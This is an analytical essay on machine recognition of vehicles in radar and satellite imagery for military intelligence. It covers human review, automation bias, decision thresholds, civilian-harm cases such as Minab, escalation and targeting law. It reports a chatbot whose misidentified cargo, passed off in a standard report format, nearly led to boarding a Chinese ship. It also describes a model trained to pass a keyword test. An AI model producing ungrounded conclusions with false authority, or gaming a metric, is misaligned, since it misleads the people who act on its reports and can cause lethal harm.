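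The directive also calls for an explanation of what would follow if an assumption central to an argument were wrong. Software can do this well once someone has specified which assumptions matter, for example by recalculating a count with a different false-positive rate. It can also offer alternatives, such as the five best matches for a vehicle or the three units that would fit a count. McMahon adds that a tool has to explain why each alternative is weaker, which a list of scores does not do.

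A program that reads one image can't meet the requirement that analysis draw on all available sources, though it may meet the timeliness requirement better than any analyst. The directive lets agencies apply the standards to suit a product's purpose and deadline, so a list of detections could reasonably count as source material for analysts. That argument is harder to make for a report that names a unit and goes straight to a commander.

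### Software that writes the assessment

Newer systems write such reports in full sentences. *VICoT-Agent* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns an optical satellite image into an intelligence report. In the paper's example, a language model calls tools that detect objects in the scene, crop and sharpen part of the image, identify an aircraft type and read a ship's hull number. The model then searches the web for these details and writes the report.

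The system stores every decision, tool call and result in order, so a reader can trace a statement back to the step that produced it, which is much of what the sourcing rules require. But this record doesn't stop errors from spreading. Sharpening adds detail that resembles the tool's training images, which is risky when the next step reads a hull number from the result. If one digit is wrong, the web search will return accurate, cited facts about the wrong ship. As with signature equipment, misreading a hull number leads to a whole set of false conclusions.

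A smaller version of the system runs on one graphics card and takes 10 to 15 seconds per image. It was trained on about 4,400 sequences of steps that a larger model had generated from 364 images. Wang and colleagues report that this training raised its BLEU score by three points. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reference text, so a report that names the wrong ship can still score well.

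In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a small language model to explain satellite images of remote areas and, in particular, to recognise surface-to-air missile sites. In the last phase of training, they rewarded the model for using military keywords on images of missile sites and for avoiding them on civilian images. The test similarly searches the explanation for such words, so an answer containing "missile" can pass even if it describes the wrong launchers or invents a radar.

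MilChat found more than 80% of the military sites, with a precision of 98%. The test set had 203 military images and 100 civilian ones, which works out to about three false alarms among the 100. At the same error rates, a search of 10,000 images that included ten missile sites would produce about eight correct reports and more than 300 false ones, each with a fluent explanation. The civilian images also came from in and around cities, whereas the missile sites were often remote, so the model may have partly learned to distinguish urban from rural scenes, much as networks learned to recognise the grass in MSTAR.

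Intelligence agencies have begun to use AI to write whole reports. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, announced in April 2026 that the agency had first generated an intelligence report with AI in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. Neither article mentions satellite images.

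Ellis also expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, while analysts still do the thinking. Directive 203 defines judgements as conclusions from information, analysis and assumptions, so a program that drafts them does some of that thinking. Comparing drafts with the standards suits software better. A program can easily find a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence, or an estimate without an endnote, but it can't tell from the draft whether 3% or 6% of the other vehicles in a valley look like tanks on radar.

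## What human judgement adds and when it fails

The usual reply to worries about recognition errors is that a person checks the result and will catch the mistakes. That reply assumes four things about the reviewer:

1. The reviewer has time to look at each reported object.
2. The reviewer can read the image well enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one.
3. The reviewer has evidence that the software lacked.
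4. The reviewer is willing to disagree with the software.

All four conditions are less certain to be met with radar images than with photographs, because a vehicle appears as only a few bright points on a dim patch. Even a reviewer who meets all four fairly well will leave many errors in the list.

### Reviewing the 47 reported tanks

In the valley with 20 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the software reported 18 real tanks and about 29 false ones, so 38% of its reports were correct. A strict reviewer checking the list for errors might delete 70% of the false tanks and 10% of the real ones, while a lenient reviewer might delete 30% and 5%. These rates are invented, but Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008) measured comparable ones in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, where 20 analysts rejected about 60% of the false marks on a set of radar images and 16% of the correct ones.

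| Reviewer | Real tanks left | False tanks left | Reports left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 29.4 | 47.4 | 38% |
| Lenient | 17.1 | 20.6 | 37.7 | 45% |
| At the rates of Setter and colleagues | 15.1 | 11.8 | 26.9 | 56% |
| Strict | 16.2 | 8.8 | 25.0 | 65% |

Precision depends on how much more often the reviewer keeps a real tank than a false one. The strict reviewer keeps 90% of the real tanks and 30% of the false ones, which triples the ratio of real to false. The lenient reviewer keeps 95% of the real tanks and 70% of the false ones, which raises the ratio by only about a third. A reviewer who kept 90% of the real tanks would have to delete 94% of the false ones to reach 90% precision.

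Deleting reports can't bring back the two tanks that the software missed, and every reviewer in the table loses at least one more.

Human review also changes the error rates needed to correct a count. The strict reviewer and the software together have a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. If an agency put the 25 reports left after review into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the rates for the software alone, 90% and 3%, it would get about minus six tanks. Testers therefore have to measure the software and its reviewers as one system.

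### Time and skill

Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare [Book excerpt]*, reports that computer vision raised the number of targets US forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds around the clock. According to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, operators approve or reject targets by clicking through them on a screen. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take about 104 eight-hour shifts a day.

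The analysts in the experiment by Setter and colleagues worked much faster than that, taking about four seconds per vehicle at their own pace. At that speed, one person could get through 5,000 vehicles in less than six hours, so there may well be time for a quick look at each, and the experiment shows how much a quick look achieves.

Setter and colleagues pasted 10 to 18 MSTAR vehicles into each of 72 radar scenes. The targets were a tank and two kinds of troop carrier, and the distractors were a truck and a bulldozer. Red ellipses simulated the output of recognition software. They surrounded 80% of the targets, and one ellipse in five was on a distractor. The analysts had to examine every vehicle, with or without an ellipse, and mark the targets.

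The analysts found about 79% of the targets and wrongly marked about 26% of the distractors. Both figures were similar to the simulated software's, so the analysts' review did little to improve the list. Because they had rejected most of the software's false marks, they must have added many of their own on trucks and bulldozers that it had not marked.

Setter and colleagues recruited 25 analysts with a background in reading radar images but excluded five from these results because they performed so poorly. In a second experiment, a camera tracked the eye movements of nine analysts. They never looked at about 6% of the vehicles and examined some others twice, apparently because they lost track of where they had already looked. The scenes held at most 18 vehicles, far fewer than the valley did.

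### Evidence the software lacked

A reviewer who sees only a chip and the word "tank" has the same pixels as the software and usually less practice with them. Reference pictures don't seem to help much. Setter and colleagues let the analysts call up a photograph, a radar image and sketches of each vehicle type in half of the trials, and accuracy was the same with or without them. When asked what else would help, the analysts suggested pictures of how the vehicles typically deploy and statistics such as how many usually appear together.

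Those suggestions suit people, who are good at reading a formation in its setting and may also know what a source reported yesterday. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters that clever adversaries would find ways to confuse the models, but he trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years of experience to notice quickly and have the models adjusted (Defense Writers Group, 2024). He also said that labelling training data places an additional demand on the time of those analysts, who are the people best able to review reports.

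The software could show reviewers which parts of each image chip most influenced its answer. Shaya cites an experiment in which Heiligers and Huizing made such maps for a network that was 97.6% accurate on MSTAR. For six of the ten vehicle types, the network relied on the background clutter. If a map highlights the grass instead of the vehicle, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the network's identification, even if they can't identify the vehicle themselves.

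Extra output can also mislead when the software raises many false alarms. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an experiment by Entin and colleagues in which people looked for targets among silhouettes. Of the three versions tested, the one that showed the three closest matches for each marked object gave the best results when the software's false-alarm rate was 10% and the worst when it was 40%.

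### Comparing people with software

In 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison of soldiers and Maven for the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *NYT* (York, 2024), an article in the Kyiv Independent, repeats its findings that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The comparison covered several kinds of imagery, so it doesn't show how either performed on radar, and the software is now more than two years old.

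The figures also leave out false alarms, so software that called every vehicle a tank would score 100% for identifying tanks. A fairer comparison uses a receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of targets found against the share of false alarms as the observer becomes less cautious. *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context* (Ewing, Redding and Kettler, 2007) reports such curves for analysts reading radar images under conditions as close as possible to their normal work.

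Even so, the 2024 figures show why it matters how people and software are combined. Suppose their errors are independent. If soldiers look only at what the software has flagged, together they identify 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50% of the tanks, which is worse than either alone. If both search the whole image and the report includes every tank that either finds, they miss only 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6%, though the report also includes the false alarms of both. In practice the errors overlap, because a tank under a net is hard for both to identify, so the difference between the two arrangements would be smaller.

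A later NGA page suggests that the software has reached human performance or is on the way to it. It says that Maven has already helped military commands with objectives that include improving the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The page gives no figures and doesn't specify the test set, the sensor or the people who set the standard. The standard would be much lower if it included the five analysts whom Setter and colleagues left out.

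Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and some may well now beat people at finding vehicles in clear optical images. The same models may not beat people on radar images of a new place, and an average score over all of an agency's imagery would not show whether they do.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for more evidence once the output is available. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject software even when it is more reliable than human judgement.

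*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. The person answered, usually received advice, and could then change the answer. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", described as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

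People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 19% among those least familiar with AI, 29% among the moderately familiar, and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little.

These rates measure reliance on advice, which is often sensible. In the practice rounds, people averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had almost nothing to lose by taking advice.

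In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. When an algorithm's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

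Both figures probably understate how often people gave up a right answer. The number of trials suggests that the analysis included people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice, so they had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), the cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers and the civilians about 35%. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of all the rounds they counted. That figure seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer, so it is a poor measure of aversion.

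The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. People with some training may therefore make good use of an error rate if NGA includes one in its label for machine-made products.

Results from cadets on the aircraft task may not apply to analysts, because reading radar is much harder to learn. Professionals may also resist bad advice better. Of 13 studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias. The four that did not all tested experts on their own kind of work, and the studies that did find bias among experts found much less of it. Several of the other studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

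More worryingly, people make more of these errors when the software is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. A reviewer who has approved 99 correct reports in a row is poorly prepared to catch an error in the hundredth. More accurate software could therefore weaken the human check on it.

Two experiments tested the effect directly on radar images. See and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to find a Scud missile launcher in images with a resolution of about 1.2 metres, at which the 13-metre launcher is about 11 pixels long. The volunteers viewed 180 images both with and without four boxes marking candidates from a CFAR detector. The boxes made them more confident but not faster or more accurate. In a third of the images, all four boxes were in the wrong place, and the volunteers did worse on these than when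 they saw them without boxes. None of the volunteers had used radar operationally.

The red ellipses seem to have influenced the analysts tested by Setter and colleagues. The analysts marked 84% of the targets that had an ellipse and 79% of all targets, which implies that they marked only about 59% of the targets without one. Unless the targets without ellipses were harder to recognise, the ellipse alone made an analyst much more likely to call a vehicle a target. Eye tracking supports this explanation, because the analysts looked longer at vehicles with an ellipse.

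### Releasing products without review

Urgency is the best reason to skip human review. See and colleagues note that a mobile missile launcher can leave within three to five minutes of firing. A ten-minute review would make the report more reliable, but the launcher could be gone before the review was finished.

Supporters can also argue that the reviewer introduces errors. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, told Manson that the problem with war had always been the humans, who are inefficient and get tired. The analysts who overlooked 6% of the vehicles and produced a list no better than the simulated software's are evidence for this view. If software consistently mislabels 3% of trucks, an agency can measure that rate and correct the count, but a reviewed count is harder to correct because reviewers' error rates vary with the person and the hour. On this argument, a review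 can use up scarce analysts and make the product later and less predictable without making it more accurate.

The assumption that the software's error rates are stable is weak, because they can change with the ground, the viewing angle and the mix of vehicles. No one will notice such a change unless someone looks at the product. People are good at noticing gross errors, such as storage tanks reported as a tank company, even if they can't tell a T-62 from a BMP-2.

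Human reviewers are much worse at noticing gradual errors than large, strange ones. When the false-positive rate doubled from 3% to 6% in the second valley, a reviewer with the error rates that Setter and colleagues measured would have rejected 50% of the reports instead of 43%, and would probably not have seen the increase as a sign of a problem. The strongest case for review is therefore that it protects against large, strange errors, including those an enemy has arranged.

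Opponents can add that people act soonest on the most urgent reports, which leaves the least time for another source to correct them. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that warning and positive identification are a "no-fail mission". Cukor instead took the risk of pushing minimally tested systems into real wars, arguing that only use would improve them and teach people to trust them. Yet he later told Manson that those who use the technology need to know its flaws.

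Whether a report should be released without human review depends largely on what the recipient does next. If the recipient sends a drone to check a reported launcher, or troops take cover for an hour, a false alarm wastes only a flight or some time. If the recipient fires a missile, nobody can undo the error, and the five minutes saved by skipping review do not make up for it. Release without review is easiest to defend when the next step is another observation and testers have measured the error rates in similar conditions.

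### Designing a better review

Reviewers can judge the image before they see the machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the cadets did this, and some of them still gave up right answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much judging first helps. It also takes up the time that the software was meant to save, because the analyst has to search the whole image independently. A quicker method is to show the analyst each chip without the software's label. The label then can't influence the choice between tank and truck, though the analyst still knows that the software found something there. This method also produces a record of how often the analyst and the software disagree, which the agency can follow over time.

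Referral sends only doubtful cases to an analyst, such as images with a low score or taken at an angle far from those in the reference library. It works if the software can tell which of its answers are doubtful and the analyst does better on those. In the test by Rainey and colleagues, the best network flagged a third of the images as unfamiliar. A perfect analyst checking those images would have raised overall accuracy from 87% to 94%, but one who was right 84% of the time, like the soldiers in Bloomberg's comparison, would have raised it to only 89%. Referral also lets through every error the software makes confidently on a familiar-looking object, such as a good decoy.

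An audit checks a random sample after release. It can update the error rates used for the next product, but it doesn't correct the one already released. The auditors' own errors limit its accuracy. If auditors with the error rates that Setter and colleagues measured checked all 47 tank reports from the valley, they would accept 27 and put the precision at 57%, when it is really 38%.

Missed tanks are even harder to audit. Of the about 953 vehicles that the software did not report as tanks, two were tanks. A random sample of 100 would miss both about 80% of the time. An agency can avoid both problems by mixing in images whose contents it knows, such as images of its own vehicles on a training area. These reveal the errors of the software and of the reviewers who click "approve", if neither can recognise the test images.

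A second sensor adds evidence that an analyst cannot get by studying the first image for longer. See and colleagues describe a two-sensor system for the F-15E fighter, for which the US Air Force collected data in Florida in 1995. The radar would search for missile launchers in a series of increasingly sharp images, and an infrared camera would then search the same area. On the test flights, the aircraft used its radar until it was 10 nautical miles from the vehicles, then descended and used the infrared camera until it flew over them. Flying that close to a real enemy would put the crew at risk.

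Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that an identification should rest on several overlapping sources, and that NGA was running at least three tests of "multimodal" models, which he described as connecting images with text. Such models may be very useful, but one that describes a radar image in words adds no new observation of the vehicle. Text counts as a second source only if it comes from somewhere other than the image, such as an intercepted message.

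The second sensor also has to be able to distinguish real tanks from the objects the radar system mistook for them. An infrared camera that detects warm engines can expose a wooden decoy, but the false tanks in the valley are trucks and troop carriers, which also have warm engines. A sharp optical image would help more. If it let an analyst keep 95% of the real tanks and only 5% of the false ones, precision would rise from 38% to 92%. This check would require daylight, a clear sky and vehicles that had not moved since the radar image was taken.

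## What follows from a wrong estimate

The list of 47 reported tanks, of which 18 were real, could be good enough for one decision and far too poor for another. If an estimate includes a force that isn't there, a commander may move troops to meet it, fire at it or tell the government that an enemy is mobilising. A commander may also leave a road unguarded because the estimate missed a real force.

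An army that misses an enemy force usually discovers the mistake when that force attacks. In November 1950 the US command in Tokyo estimated that there were no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea. There were roughly 300,000. They had marched at night and hidden by day, and within weeks they drove the United Nations forces out of the north. But an army may never discover that it reported a force that didn't exist, because if troops reach a valley where tanks were reported and find none, the easiest explanation is that the tanks have left.

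The software's threshold trades one error against the other, so choosing it requires knowing which costs more.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that the force is there. L1 is the loss from acting when it isn't, and L2 is the loss from holding back when it is, each compared with the right decision in the same situation. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L1 from acting and p × L2 from holding back. Acting is better if

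p × L2 > (1 − p) × L1,

which is the same as

p > L1 / (L1 + L2).

If L1 is nine times L2, the bar is 0.9. Only the ratio of the losses matters, and it differs greatly between decisions. The losses in this table are invented:

| Action | L1 | L2 | Act if p exceeds | At 38%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn troops to take cover | 1 | 49 | 2% | Yes |
| Send a reconnaissance drone | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes |
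| Strike | 9 | 1 | 90% | No |

No single threshold in the software can serve all three. At 90%, the software would withhold most of the reports that troops need as warnings, and at 2% it would send strike planners a list of mostly false targets. It is better for the software to pass on each report with its probability and let each user apply their own threshold, but this works only if the scores are calibrated. With an overconfident network like the one Lee and Kim tested, a typical answer could pass the threshold for a strike even though its true probability is below it.

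The losses from wrong estimates can also change as a warning system is used. With a warning threshold of 2%, as many as 49 in 50 warnings could be false, and troops who have repeatedly taken cover for false alarms may stop responding to warnings.

Requiring high confidence in each decision does not keep the total number of errors low when there are many decisions. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month. If each of the 13,000 targets had had a 99% chance of being right, about 130 would still have been wrong.

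Three recent cases show how errors of this kind can lead, or nearly lead, to armed action. No public evidence links any of them to a recognition error in a radar image, so they can't show how often such errors cause harm. They are more useful for understanding how a detection or a report leads to a decision.

### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home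 from work at an olive press.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi's account also combines two sources, taking the detection from Manson's book on Maven and the description of the attack from Barakat.

If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people in the middle of a raid wrongly judged it to be a threat. A system with perfect recall and precision for vehicles would have produced the same report. The human observers had not noticed the vehicle, which would count as a miss in a test, but the three men would probably have got home if the software had missed it too.

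### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026 the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four unnamed people told CNN that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials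 examined the basis for the report and stopped the operation.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the account rests on CNN's unnamed sources. The sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

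The error came from reading documents, but a machine-made force estimate based on images could mislead in the same way. The familiar format hid that a chatbot had drawn the central conclusion. A label like NGA's, or an endnote naming the chatbot as the source of the claim about the cargo, might have led someone to check the claim before any aircraft took off.

The decision rule helps explain why the report was so dangerous. Boarding the ship by mistake could have led to a clash with China, so L1 was very large. But letting nuclear components through would also have done great harm, which lowers the probability needed to justify boarding. If the two losses were equal, that probability would be 50%, and a confident report in the usual format could easily make the true probability seem higher. In such a case it is worth checking before deciding, and a cargo ship moving at 25 km/h usually leaves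 hours to do so.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site in Minab as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once been part of a military base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which found that intelligence maps did not show that the building had long since been converted to civilian use, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a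 human made the final decision.

Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, reports that a later Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an internal review who blamed outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the platform through which the military uses Maven. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

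These accounts may be compatible. A program can process an outdated record as its designers intended and still recommend a school as a target. People failed to update the record, and people relied on a list built from it.

Better object recognition would probably not have helped, because the building was where the map showed it and only its use had changed. A radar image would show much the same walls before and after the conversion. Other evidence of the change was easy to find. The commentator Hudson points out that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

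Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The AI checks could catch similar errors if they use different data from the targeting program, but they will repeat its mistake if both use the same outdated map.

People make such errors without AI too. O'Connor compares Minab with the case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's radar system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

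### Civilian deaths after Maven's introduction

Individual cases can't show whether Maven has made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published with Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, tries to answer this with data from Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. These are the article's figures for the two years on either side, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with the deaths per strike added:

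| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the greater number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 32 in 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

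The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (*New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, 2020) that this led to air strikes that would not have happened before. The number of strikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, the period before Maven includes strikes under both sets of rules, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change.

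In a parallel case, civilian deaths from US and coalition air strikes in Afghanistan rose by 330% between 2016 and 2019. A report by the Costs of War Project at Brown University linked the rise to looser rules and fewer troops on the ground. The US military called the report one-sided, according to AFP.

The death counts are also disputed. In early 2020 the US military acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. Airwars now estimates at least 104 for just the four years around Maven's arrival, so it has either found more evidence or changed which claims it includes.

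Palantir replied to the investigation that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one of its tools, which requires operators to check for nearby schools, hospitals and housing. This check could well prevent some deaths, but the tool's users choose the data sources, and the check would miss a school that isn't in them. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence while making greater use of AI to reduce civilian harm.

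Shabibi is right that no public evidence shows Maven reducing harm. The Somali data don't show that it increased harm either, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. If Maven had an effect, it was most plausibly by helping find more targets, which led to more strikes. In that case deaths could rise even if the software made each strike slightly safer.

A better answer would need to compare strikes made with and without the software under the same rules. That requires a record of which strikes used it, and the military may not have one. In February 2024 US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that computer vision had helped to identify threats. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that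 a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

### Escalation

A wrong estimate can do more damage in a crisis because the other side reacts to the response. Suppose an analyst counts 54 tanks in a valley that holds 20 and reports a regiment, and the commander moves a brigade forward to meet it. The other side correctly detects the approaching brigade and sends reinforcements, which then seem to confirm the original false report.

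Systematic overcounting can start an arms race between two sides that only want to match each other. For example, each side might have 100 tanks near a border and software that overcounts by 20%. The first side's software reports 120 enemy tanks, so that side increases its own force to 120. The other side's software counts these as 144, so it builds up to 144. By the sixth move, one side has about 299 tanks, although neither wanted more than the other. A weaker response would limit the buildup. If each side kept 100 tanks plus half of the reported excess over 100, both forces would settle at 125. Real governments also have other sources and don't match counts so mechanically.

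Automated monitoring also involves so many checks that even a low error rate can produce several false warnings. If two countries each check 1,000 sites a day with software that wrongly reports unusual activity once in 10,000 checks, they will make 60,000 checks in a 30-day crisis and can expect a total of six false warnings. If several have the same cause, such as snow, they could arrive on the same day and look like a mobilisation.

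In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had little time and no better data than the system, but he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm.

Automated imagery can also calm a crisis. Radar can take images at night and through cloud, so it could disprove a rumour of an attack within hours by showing tanks still parked in their barracks. This works only if both governments believe the images.

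### The search for mobile nuclear missiles

Russia, China and North Korea keep some nuclear missiles on large trucks, so that an enemy can't be sure of destroying them all in a first strike. If radar satellites could find these launchers, these countries would have reason to disperse them early in a crisis, or even to fire the missiles before losing them.

Scholars disagree about whether such a search can work. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors, including radar satellites, were making mobile missiles much easier to find. They used the example of North Korea, which is small and has a limited number of roads for launchers to use. Since then companies have launched many more radar satellites, and software can search the images as they arrive. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter were more sceptical. They argued in *Should the United States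 Reject MAD?* (2016) that the United States could not reliably destroy China's ability to retaliate, and that China could respond to new American capabilities. A launcher can hide in a tunnel or drive off between satellite passes, and its owner can build decoys or jam the radar.

The 1991 Gulf War favours the sceptics. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks whose radar and infrared signatures resembled a launcher's. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, as Lieber and Press would point out, but a tanker truck can still resemble a launcher in a radar image.

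If a country has 20 launchers and an attacker's search finds each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 is only 36%. A single missed launcher could destroy a city, so L1 includes that loss as well as the harm from starting a nuclear war. Positions also go out of date quickly. With 20 minutes between images, a truck driving at 40 km/h could be 13 km from its last recorded position.

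A reliable disarming strike therefore still looks very difficult against a large country that takes precautions, and less difficult against a small one with few launchers. But fear of a strike can be dangerous even if the search for launchers would fail. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 study for the research organisation RAND that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends at least as much on what an adversary believes AI can do as on what it can do. So a supplier who exaggerates the accuracy of recognition software could add to the danger if a nuclear-armed rival believes the claim.

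### The legal duty to verify

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, regulates how attackers must deal with uncertainty about a target. Poland and Germany, which are both buying recognition software for radar images, are parties to it. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one.
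- Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.
- Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that such an object isn't contributing to military action.

States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Britain has declared that it applies the rule on doubtful persons only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. An outdated database can prevent these rules on doubt from applying. If it lists a school as part of a military base, there might be no doubt about the target, so the school's protection depends on the duty to verify.

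The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It does accept a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds all states. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* rejected a legal presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

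None of these rules sets a percentage. The relevant figure is the share of reported tanks that are military vehicles of any kind, because a military truck that software mistakes for a tank is still a military objective. The first valley's 47 reported tanks included 18 tanks, about 21 troop carriers and about 8 trucks. Even if all the trucks were civilian, 82% of the reported tanks would be military vehicles, although only 38% were tanks. In a valley where all the other vehicles were civilian, the same 38% precision would mean that 62% of the reported tanks were civilian vehicles. A commander who fired at one based on the label alone would be more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a tank, and firing on that basis is very hard to reconcile with either the protocol or the Pentagon's manual.

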